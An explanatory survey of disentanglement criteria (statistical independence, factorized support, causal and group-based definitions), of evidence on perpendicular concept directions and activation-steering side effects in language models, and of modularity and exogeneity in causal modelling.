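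Suppose that height and foot length are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are then independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The sum represents overall size, and the difference represents foot length relative to height. A method that rewards independence will favor these two variables over height and foot length, the two we would want.

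Träuble and colleagues found much the same pattern in practice. They trained 4,260 models on sets of simple images in which they had correlated chosen pairs of factors. When they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle, one number in the code typically varied with both factors along the main trend, and another varied with departures from it. The table shows how entangled the two factors were on the Shapes3D data set. Higher scores mean more entanglement.

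| Correlation between size and angle | Score for size and angle | Median score for other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The effect was smaller on the other two data sets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

Using labels for just 100 images, Träuble and colleagues corrected the codes after training and reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without labeling which one, and many of these models reached a perfect disentanglement score despite strong correlations. Such pairs show what can change while everything else stays the same, which the frequencies of single images don't reveal.

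The models could handle new combinations despite entanglement. One model that had mixed size and angle could still reconstruct large objects at angles where its training data had no large objects.

### Turning the axes

Rotating a pair of factors by 45 degrees shows what different criteria can detect. Let X and Y be the true factors, and let

U = (X + Y)/√2 and V = (Y − X)/√2.

U and V together contain all the information in X and Y, but U and V each depend on both X and Y. A useful criterion for disentanglement should therefore rank X and Y above U and V. The table compares statistical independence with factorized support, which requires every value of one variable to occur with every value of the other.

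| True factors X and Y | X and Y independent? | U and V independent? | Support of X and Y | Support of U and V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | yes | yes | whole plane | whole plane |
| Uniform, independent | yes | no, but uncorrelated | square | diamond |
| Uniform, correlation 0.9 | no | no, but uncorrelated | square | diamond |
| Normal, correlation 0.8 | no | yes | whole plane | whole plane |

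In the first row, X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Their joint density depends only on x² + y², which equals u² + v², so U and V have the same joint density after the rotation. Both pairs therefore satisfy both criteria.

In the second row, X and Y are uniform between −1 and 1. U and V are uncorrelated because X and Y have the same variance, but their support is a diamond. U reaches its maximum of √2 only when X and Y are both 1, and then V must be 0. When U is 0, V can be anything from −√2 to √2. The diamond fills half of the square in which U and V each range from −√2 to √2, so half of the combinations are missing. Factorized support and a full test of independence both reject U and V, but a test of correlation does not.

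For the third row, suppose Y equals X 90% of the time and is otherwise an independent draw from the same distribution. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, but any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Rotating them into U and V reduces the correlation to zero. A method that penalizes correlation will therefore select U and V, whereas one based on factorized support will correctly select X and Y.

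The last row is the example of height and foot length. Requiring independence leads to the wrong pair, and requiring factorized support doesn't rule out either pair, because a normally distributed variable can take any value. Factorized support is therefore useful mainly for factors with a bounded range.

### Factors that share a cause

One argument for allowing correlated factors is causal. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) call the process that generates the data disentangled if its factors don't affect each other, even if they have common causes. Formally, each factor is a function of the common causes and its own independent noise, and the data are a function of the factors and more noise. The factors can therefore be correlated, as Cheryl's bananas and migraines are.

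Suter and colleagues describe a robot that handles objects from 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are then statistically dependent, but repainting an object doesn't change its shape.

Under this definition, a researcher can test whether a number in the code represents only shape by holding the shape fixed, changing the colour, and measuring how much the number changes. Suter and colleagues show how to estimate this change from existing data, but the researcher has to know the true factors for each image.

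Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, looked for a consequence of the causal definition that can be observed without labels. They proved that factors have factorized support if they don't affect each other and no value of their common cause rules out any value of any factor, a condition called positivity. Learning one factor's value can make some values of the common cause more likely, but under positivity it can't rule any of them out. Each of them still allows every value of the other factors, so all of those factor values remain possible.

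Wang and Jordan illustrate a violation with photographs of animals. They assume that rabbits can't swim, so the feature "the animal is a rabbit" excludes the feature "the background is the sea", and they conclude that the two features are entangled. But the combination could also be missing because the photographer's choice of location determines both the animal and the background. In that case, neither feature affects the other, but positivity fails. Likewise, in the 3D printer example, shape and colour satisfy Suter and colleagues' definition, but some combinations never occur.

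Factorized support also does not guarantee causal separation, as Wang and Jordan acknowledge. A coin and its faulty copy have factorized support, even though the coin affects the copy.

Independence and factorized support aren't enough to identify the right factors. Suppose two independent factors are uniformly distributed over a square, and we rotate each circle in the middle of the square around the centre by a different angle, leaving the edges fixed. The new coordinates are still uniform over the square, so they are independent and have factorized support, but in the middle each depends on both factors. Wang and Jordan prove that factorized support does identify the factors, up to reordering and rescaling, under further assumptions. One is that if a new coordinate depends on a factor anywhere, it depends on that factor everywhere, which rules out this rotation. They credit five other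 researchers with a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

### Scoring the gaps

To measure how far a representation is from factorized support, Wang and Jordan first rescale each of its numbers to run from 0 to 1. Their independence-of-support score is the greatest distance from a point in the resulting square, or cube in higher dimensions, to the nearest value the representation takes. The score is 0 when those values fill the square. For the diamond it is about 0.35, the distance from a corner of the square to the nearest edge of the diamond.

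Wang and Jordan tested the score on four image data sets, subsampled so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8. They made entangled versions of the factors by adding random polynomials that mixed them, and counted how often each score rated the true factors as less entangled than the mixed versions.

| Data set | Independence-of-support score | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.8% | 85.8% |
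| dSprites | 98.0% | 16.2% |
| SmallNORB | 96.8% | 7.0% |
| Cars3D | 89.2% | 9.0% |

On three of the data sets, total correlation did far worse than guessing because it usually gave the entangled version the better score. The comparison favors the support score, since the true factors take values on a regular grid and the polynomials distort the grid's shape. The comparison doesn't show how well the support score detects entanglement that leaves the shape intact, such as stirring.

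### Training for factorized support

Roth and colleagues arrived at the same idea independently and turned it into a training penalty, which they call Hausdorff Factorized Support. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the furthest that any point in either set is from the other set. The penalty works as follows:

1. Encode a batch of 64 images, which gives 64 codes of ten numbers each.
2. Choose two of the ten positions in the code, and plot the 64 images as points on a plane.
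3. Combine every value in the first position with every value in the second. This gives 4,096 points, which approximate what the support would be if it were factorized.
4. For each of these points, find the distance to the nearest of the 64 real ones, and keep the largest distance.
5. Repeat this for other pairs of positions and add up the results. Ten positions make 45 pairs, but Roth and colleagues normally use 25 because more bring little benefit.
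6. Multiply the total by a chosen weight, and add it to the reconstruction error that training minimizes.

If a batch had only two images, with codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the missing combinations would be (0, 1) and (1, 0), each a distance of 1 from the nearest real point. Training could remove the penalty on this distance by giving every image the same code, but then the decoder couldn't reconstruct the images.

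The penalty checks only pairs of numbers, so it would miss a constraint like the one on two coins and their parity. Roth and colleagues accept this because no realistic data set contains every combination of many factors. The pairwise penalty also worked better in practice, reaching a disentanglement score of 76.9 on data without correlations, compared with at most 66.9 for versions that sampled combinations of all ten numbers.

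Their experiments covered more than 20,000 models, three image datasets and up to 14 patterns of correlation. Some patterns linked one, two or three pairs of factors, and others linked one factor to all the rest. They trained each model on correlated data and tested it on uncorrelated data. The score, from 0 to 100, is high when each number in the code helps predict only one true factor. The table gives the median scores of a β-VAE without and with the new penalty.

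| Correlations in training | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.7 → 91.2 | 32.2 → 49.9 | 25.6 → 32.8 |
| one pair | 71.6 → 80.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 20.5 → 28.4 |
| two pairs | 55.6 → 67.6 | 7.5 → 17.3 | 23.6 → 28.0 |
| three pairs | 37.1 → 47.9 | not possible | 11.6 → 14.3 |
| one factor with all others | 38.0 → 63.5 | 11.4 → 15.8 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

Roth and colleagues advertise an improvement of up to 61%. Their table contains larger relative gains, but the largest are on dSprites, where the baseline was very low. Across the 14 comparisons, the typical gain is about a third, or between 9 and 10 points, and many of the scores are still poor. On MPI3D, the best results came from setting the weight on the β-VAE's own penalty to zero, which removed the reward for independence.

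The reason the penalty works is less clear. Scores also rose when the training factors were independent, where assuming independence did no harm, so relaxing a false assumption can't be the whole explanation. In the correlated data, every combination of factor values had some probability, but it was often negligible. For the strongest pairwise correlations, combining the lowest value of one factor with the highest of the other was about 10²² times less likely than combining two matching values. Such a combination would never have appeared in training, so the support was factorized only in theory.

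Roth and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could recover the true factors from the codes when the correlations changed between training and testing. The penalty improved accuracy by up to 28%, but only slightly when the correlations changed little. It helped more when labels were scarce. With uncorrelated data, the relative improvement rose from 4% with plenty of labels to 45% with few.

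The penalty may also help researchers choose a model without labels. Models whose codes came closer to factorized support on the training data tended to have better disentanglement scores on the test data, although this relationship weakened as the correlations grew stronger.

### A definition based on transformations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define disentanglement without mentioning probabilities. They start from a group of transformations, which is a set of changes that can be combined and undone. In their example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves one side reappears on the opposite side. The group splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it has three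 parts and each kind of change affects only its matching part.

A part can contain several numbers. For example, the part for colour could hold a single hue or separate amounts of red, green and blue.

This definition allows any correlation between position and colour, but for this grid it implies variation independence, meaning that every combination is possible. If horizontal moves can take the object to any column without changing its colour, and colour changes can give it any hue without moving it, then every column can occur with every hue.

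Higgins and colleagues' definition of disentanglement can rule out factors even when they are statistically independent. For example, a program could sample an object's angles of rotation about three axes independently. But turning the object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. The group of rotations therefore doesn't split into one subgroup per axis, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that a single part of the representation should contain all three angles.

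The definitions disagree about several of these examples:

| Two factors | Statistical independence | No effect on each other | Factorized support | Separate transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background, with a common cause that makes some pairs rare | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shape and colour, when printers can't make some pairs | no | yes | no | no |
| A coin and an imperfect copy of it | no | no | yes | no |
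| Rotation angles about two axes, drawn separately | yes | yes | yes | no |

A group can split in more than one way. Suppose the grid has as many columns as there are hues. We could replace horizontal moves with a change that moves the object one column to the right and shifts its hue by one step. These combined changes and colour changes generate the same transformations as before, but the split now mixes position with colour. Higgins and colleagues call such splits unnatural and leave finding the natural one to later work. They expect that an agent could find it by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) treats such interaction as a requirement for learning these representations.

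### What can replace independence

More recent work looks for other constraints that can identify the factors. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they act on the observed data instead of how they are distributed. Changing how often different combinations occur doesn't affect whether factors are separate in this sense, even if it makes them correlated. The paper proposes several criteria, including some based on sparsity, and proves that each one identifies the factors or groups of factors under assumptions about the process that turns factors into data, without any statistical assumptions.

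*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) combines a local geometric constraint on that process with a global constraint on the factors. If there is no global constraint, a model can explain the data perfectly without finding any meaningful factors. Statistical independence can serve as the global constraint, but so can labels, other side information, or knowledge of the factors' support.

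If the support is known, the only ambiguity left comes from the rigid movements that leave it unchanged. For a square, these are quarter turns and reflections, which only swap the two factors or reverse their direction. A 45-degree turn would produce a diamond, so the known support excludes it. If the support is the whole plane, as it is for normal factors, every rotation leaves it unchanged, so knowing it doesn't help to choose the axes.

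## Do perpendicular concept directions in a language model show that the concepts are separate?

Perpendicular directions are weak evidence that two concepts are separate in a language model. The angle between two directions depends on how a researcher chooses to measure it, and almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Changing a model's activations along one concept's direction often affects other concepts too.

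### Concepts as directions

We can treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman, corresponds to a direction in this space. If so, steering the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations should change that concept in the output.

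Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that go by this name:

- Pairs of words that differ in only one concept differ in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- A linear probe can detect the concept from the activations.
- Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept without changing other concepts.

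Only the last claim requires the concepts to be separate.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a direction, and a weak version, in which some do. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

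A concept can also have different directions in different contexts. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 vision models on several kinds of image, such as handwritten digits and raised fingers. The change from two to three had a consistent direction within each kind of image in every model, but that direction carried over to another kind in only 47% of comparisons.

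### What perpendicular vectors do

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 2) and (3, −1), it is 3 − 2 = 1. Two vectors are perpendicular if their inner product is zero. Dividing the inner product by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. (Structural independence, which earlier work called orthogonality, has nothing to do with angles.)

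A language model's last step uses inner products. The last layer turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), and each word y in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes these log-odds by v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). So steering at the last layer leaves the odds between two words unchanged exactly when v is perpendicular to the difference between their output vectors.

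Suppose a model represents words in two dimensions. The step from male to female words is (1, 0), and the step from English to French words is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular.

| Vector added | Change in log-odds of female over male | Change in log-odds of French over English |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |

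Steering with the gender direction itself also makes French more likely, but steering with the second vector changes only gender. A researcher can therefore control concepts separately at the last layer even if their output directions aren't perpendicular, as long as the direction of the concept being steered isn't a combination of the other concepts' directions.

### Causal separability

Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined output. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not causally separable, because the value of one restricts the value of the other.

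Despite its name, causal separability is variation independence, so separable concepts may well be correlated in ordinary text, as Park, Choe and Veitch note. For example, French text might be disproportionately about men.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later defined the term differently in *When Language Representations Interact*. They call two concepts causally separable if intervening on one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. A coin and its faulty copy are separable by the first definition but not by the second.

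### Choosing how to measure angles

The ordinary inner product between output vectors has no special status, because a model's probabilities don't determine it. Suppose two concepts have the output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate of every output vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, every probability stays the same, but the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

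Park, Choe and Veitch respond by defining a causal inner product as any inner product that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that a random word's scores on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a word drawn from the vocabulary is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice of inner product but leaves one free positive number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1, which gives

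⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. This amounts to rescaling the space so that the output vectors are equally spread out in all directions, which is known as whitening, and then taking the ordinary inner product. If the output vectors in the example above were equally spread before the doubling, whitening makes (2, 1) and (2, −1) perpendicular again, since 4/4 − 1 = 0.

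A causal inner product is defined as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. Some inner product will make any set of directions perpendicular, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. A few dozen concept directions in a space with thousands of dimensions normally meet this condition, so the existence of a causal inner product is not evidence about the model. The formula for the inner product above uses only the output vectors, with no list of which concepts are separable, so whether it makes separable concepts perpendicular is an empirical question.

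### What the experiments found

Park, Choe and Veitch tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments. They studied 27 concepts, including verb tenses, plurals, gender, capitalization and translation between languages. For each concept, they took between 4 and 63 pairs of words and averaged the differences between the two words in each pair. For 26 of the 27, individual pairs lined up with the average of the other pairs much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as a bus and its seats.

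Under the whitened inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The larger overlaps were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. Capitalization also overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns.

The ordinary inner product also worked surprisingly well for LLaMA-2, but not for Gemma-2B. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation for the LLaMA-2 result in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They show that gradient descent, the usual training method, can make the directions of independent concepts almost perpendicular even under the ordinary inner product.

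As a check, Park, Choe and Veitch plotted every vocabulary entry's scores for gender and for English–French, and found them uncorrelated. With their formula, the inner product of two concept directions equals the covariance of the two scores across the vocabulary, so the check repeats the inner-product measurement and adds no new evidence.

They also steered the model on 15 prompts for which the most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" the same. For the prompt "Long live the", adding enough of the vector made "queen" the most likely word and removed "king" from the top five. Because they added the vector after the last layer, the log-odds of each word pair must shift by the same amount on every prompt. The result therefore confirms a fact about the output vectors but doesn't test how the rest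 of the network would respond to steering.

The method also needs pairs of single words. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that no such pair captures truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in their first letters and in the playing cards they name.

### Almost everything is nearly perpendicular

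Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. If we draw two vectors of length 1 at random in n dimensions, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is a sum of n terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1/n², so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a cosine of that size corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. Even among the 351 pairs formed by 27 random directions, the largest cosine would usually be only about 0.05.

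*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a longer version of the objection, adds that whitening makes vectors closer to perpendicular. If a vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the output vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the words meant. Real vocabularies are larger, so whitening makes the vectors only approximately perpendicular.

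The essay tests this mainly on the geometry reported in a follow-up paper by Park and others about categories such as animals and mammals. It finds similar geometry in three cases where it shouldn't be meaningful:

- Words for joy had scores spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative scores.
- Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", were as nearly perpendicular as real ones.
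- Real categories kept the same geometry when random numbers replaced the trained output vectors.

Lee and colleagues think these observations weakened the evidence from perpendicular directions. They are also unconvinced by a reply in the follow-up paper, which showed that the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", but that the same test fails when a random vector r replaces "animal". Since r is nearly perpendicular to "mammal", the inner product (mammal − r) · r is close to −r · r, which can't be zero. The contrast would therefore appear whatever the model had learned.

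High dimension doesn't fully explain the angles between concept directions. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular under the ordinary inner product too, but the concept directions in Gemma-2B weren't. Chance also wouldn't produce large overlaps specifically between related concepts, so these overlaps are more informative than the near-perpendicularity of other pairs.

### Eight languages

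Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening can make unrelated directions nearly perpendicular, so they focus on the exceptions. They studied all 28 pairs of eight languages (four Germanic and four Romance), plus three other concepts, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common, such as English–French and German–Spanish, were nearly perpendicular. This is what we would expect if the languages were eight points all the same distance from each other. Two lines between such points are perpendicular if they don't share an endpoint, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5 or −0.5 if they do. Departures from this pattern followed known similarities between languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly distinguished French text from Spanish text.

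Steering shifted the log-odds of words in the expected direction, but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote. Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are largely separable but not independent, and that a safety filter developed in English might partly transfer to related languages, though they didn't test such a filter.

### Perpendicular, uncorrelated and separate

Three properties are easy to confuse here because each depends on something different.

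| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Two directions are perpendicular | the choice of inner product |
| Activations along them are uncorrelated | the texts that the model processes |
| Steering along one leaves the other concept alone | what the later layers do |

Perpendicular directions can have correlated activations. Height and foot length, for example, stay correlated when we plot them on perpendicular axes. Whitening makes concept scores uncorrelated only across the vocabulary, where every word counts equally. In real text, some words are far more common than others and certain words tend to appear together, so the scores can still be correlated.

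Perpendicular directions can also have overlapping effects. If a later layer computes politeness as the sum of two activations, changing either one changes politeness, even though the two coordinates are perpendicular. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, so later layers can still combine activations in this way. Lee and colleagues note that the theory behind the causal inner product covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations and the most effective steering in the middle layers.

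### More concepts than dimensions

A space with n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. Many researchers think that models represent more than n features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which they call superposition. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, a step of 1 along one is a step of −0.5 along each of the others. The three changes add up to zero for any vector, so no vector can change one concept alone.

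A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, but their small overlaps add up. If 100,000 features had random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a step along one would typically change each of the others by only 1/64 as much, but the squares of those changes would add up to about 24 times the square of the intended change. The effect on the output depends on whether later layers filter out small changes.

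*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage similarly, as the average squared change along all meaningful directions except the target. Its method then searches for the activations that achieve the desired change with the least damage. Geometry alone is not enough to measure actual side effects. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a test should vary the steering strength and measure the target behaviour, the behaviours that should stay the same, and any general loss of ability.

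### Steering one feature at a time

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested features from sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a language model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers generated about 380,000 sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

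The features looked well disentangled by the usual correlational measures. Most features helped predict only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then set the feature that best matched each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", to five times its normal maximum. They used probes on the last layer to measure how all the concepts changed.

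Their selectivity score divides the intended change by the sum of the changes to other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across twelve combinations of model, autoencoder and training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, so each of the seven to nine other values changed by about half as much as the target on average. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

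However, the features barely interacted. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. But effects can add up exactly without being separate. Suppose one feature raises sentiment by 3 and formality by 2, and another raises them by 1 and 4. Together they raise sentiment by 4 and formality by 6, but each feature changes both concepts.

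These results come from small models, simple sentences and one feature per concept. Some of the side effects may also arise because the features that best detect a concept in the input aren't the ones that control it in the output.

### Sixty-seven behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects in the text that models write. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, and computed a steering direction for each from prompts that encourage or discourage it. In each of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, between 47 and 52 directions reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. They steered with each reliable direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

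Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Some side effects are therefore unsurprising, since we would expect making a model more thorough to make it less concise. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

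The angle between two steering directions predicted their side effects poorly. The best of several cosine-based measures explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that cosines are symmetric, while the effects of two behaviours on each other can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Steering could also change refusals even when the steering direction had a low cosine with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which making steering vectors perpendicular didn't eliminate interference between behaviours.

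They had more success by estimating how a change at one layer would carry through to a later one and comparing the result with a probe for the other behaviour. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It needed only text from the unsteered model. The scores themselves are less certain. A second AI judge largely agreed with the first, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only four of the fifteen main behaviours they checked.

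Steering may also have no advantage over asking for a behaviour in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using eleven measures of side effects. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects, and no method that changed activations offered a clearly better trade-off than prompting.

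## What does it take for a system to be modular?

A system is modular if someone can change one of its mechanisms while the others keep working as before. The outputs of its parts may still be strongly correlated, and a lack of correlation between outputs does not guarantee that a system is modular.

The idea comes from causal modelling. Pearl describes each mechanism in a causal graph as "stable and autonomous". Richardson and colleagues add that a mechanism connects a variable to all its direct causes together, not to each separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, "autonomous" means roughly that one mechanism can be disrupted without disrupting any of the others.

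Discussions of modularity often conflate three requirements. Suppose a bakery has two electric ovens. Each oven's temperature depends on its dial setting, with some random fluctuation. The ovens can differ in how many degrees each notch on the dial adds.

| Requirement | What it means | How the ovens could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Free settings | Any parameters of one mechanism can go with any parameters of the other, so the parameters are variation independent | The manufacturer sells ovens only in matched pairs, so both always add the same number of degrees per notch |
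| Independent noise | The random influences on the two mechanisms are statistically independent | The mains voltage fluctuates, so both ovens run hot at the same times |
| Separate replacement | Replacing one mechanism leaves the other as it was | The ovens share a limited power supply, so a more powerful first oven leaves the second with fewer degrees per notch |

Each violation can occur without the others. A baker who owns a matched pair can swap one oven for another brand, and the remaining oven will heat exactly as before. Swapping one oven also doesn't change how the other heats when the voltage fluctuates. If the ovens compete for power, the baker can still get any pair of settings by adjusting the second oven after each replacement, and the fluctuations may still be independent. Only separate replacement matches the definition of modularity, but people often assume the other two properties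 along with it or offer them as evidence for it.

Two sets of equations can fit the same data even though only one of them is modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in symbols. With numbers filled in, the first set is

Y = X + U and Z = 2X + 3Y + V,

where U and V are independent noise. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives a second set,

Y = X + U and Z = 5X + W, with W = 3U + V.

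Both sets imply the same correlations between X, Y and Z. But if an experimenter assigns Y a value from outside, Z changes according to the first set but not the second.

If the first set is the true one, the second meets only one of the three requirements. Its settings are free, because its coefficients, 1 and 5, could each have had any value. Its noise terms aren't independent, because W contains U. (If U and V have equal variance, the correlation between U and W is 0.95.) And changing the mechanism for Y to Y = 2X + U also changes the 5 in the other equation to 8. The correlated noise is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that Y affects Z, since a hidden common cause of Y and Z could also produce it.

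### Exogeneity in economics

Econometricians made similar distinctions when they asked whether they could study how Y depends on X without modelling how X is generated. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, consider a variable exogenous for a particular purpose if taking it as given loses no relevant information from the sample.

The formal version, weak exogeneity, splits the joint distribution into P(x) × P(y | x), where θ stands for the parameters of P(x) and β for those of P(y | x). X is weakly exogenous if the economist can calculate whatever she wants to know from β alone, and if β and θ are variation independent (econometricians say "variation free"). If β could never exceed θ, for example, data on X alone would help to narrow down β, and an economist who ignored those data would lose information.

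Super exogeneity adds a requirement about change. It holds if β also stays the same when a new policy changes the distribution of X.

In the records of the hospital that gives higher doses to sicker patients, recovery doesn't vary with dose, so a line fitted to the data has a slope of 0. Dose is weakly exogenous for that slope because the slope could take any value whatever the average and spread of the doses. Someone who only wants to predict recovery under the current policy can therefore ignore how doctors choose doses. But dose is not super exogenous, because the slope would change from 0 to 1, the true effect of the drug, if the hospital began to choose doses at random.

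Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, argues that super exogeneity amounts to P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), which means that Y has the same relationship to X in observational data as in an experiment that sets X. He also criticizes textbook definitions that ask whether the same parameters "appear" in both P(x) and P(y | x), because the answer depends on notation. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1. If we describe their distribution by the probabilities of the four combinations, P(x) and P(y | x) both use all four numbers. If we describe the same distribution by P(X = 1) and the probability that Y = 1 for each value of X, they share no numbers.

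Pearl suggests checking instead whether the quantity of interest can change while P(y | x) stays fixed. In the following example, p₀₁ is the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1, and the other joint probabilities are labelled the same way. Y is 1 with probability 0.2 when X = 0 and 0.6 when X = 1.

| Quantity | If P(X = 1) = 0.5 | If P(X = 1) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| p₀₀p₁₁ / (p₀₁p₁₀), the odds ratio | 6 | 6 |
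| p₀₀p₀₁ / (p₁₀p₁₁) | 0.67 | 10.7 |

We can calculate the odds ratio without knowing how common X is, but not the other ratio, whatever notation we use. The odds ratio could still change under a new policy. That depends on whether P(y | x) would stay the same, which we can't learn from the distribution.

### Could independent mechanisms have produced the data?

Richardson and colleagues start from a distribution and ask whether a given arrangement of independent mechanisms could have produced it. Each mechanism has a set of inputs, which may be empty, and a set of outputs. The distribution is compatible with the arrangement if it is possible to add one noise variable per mechanism so that:

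1. the original variables keep their distribution
2. the noise variables are all jointly independent
3. each mechanism's inputs and noise together determine its outputs

If the arrangement comes from a causal graph without loops, a distribution is compatible with it exactly when the distribution has all the independences that d-separation implies. This gives a new interpretation of those independences as effects of independent mechanisms on the data.

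The definition also covers arrangements that ordinary causal graphs can't express. Two arrows into X in a causal graph represent one mechanism with two inputs, but two separate mechanisms could also each set X. If neither mechanism has any inputs, X must always take the same value, because two independent mechanisms can always agree only if neither varies. For example, if two engineers each have complete control over a valve and set it independently, they can avoid conflict only if both always choose the same fixed position.

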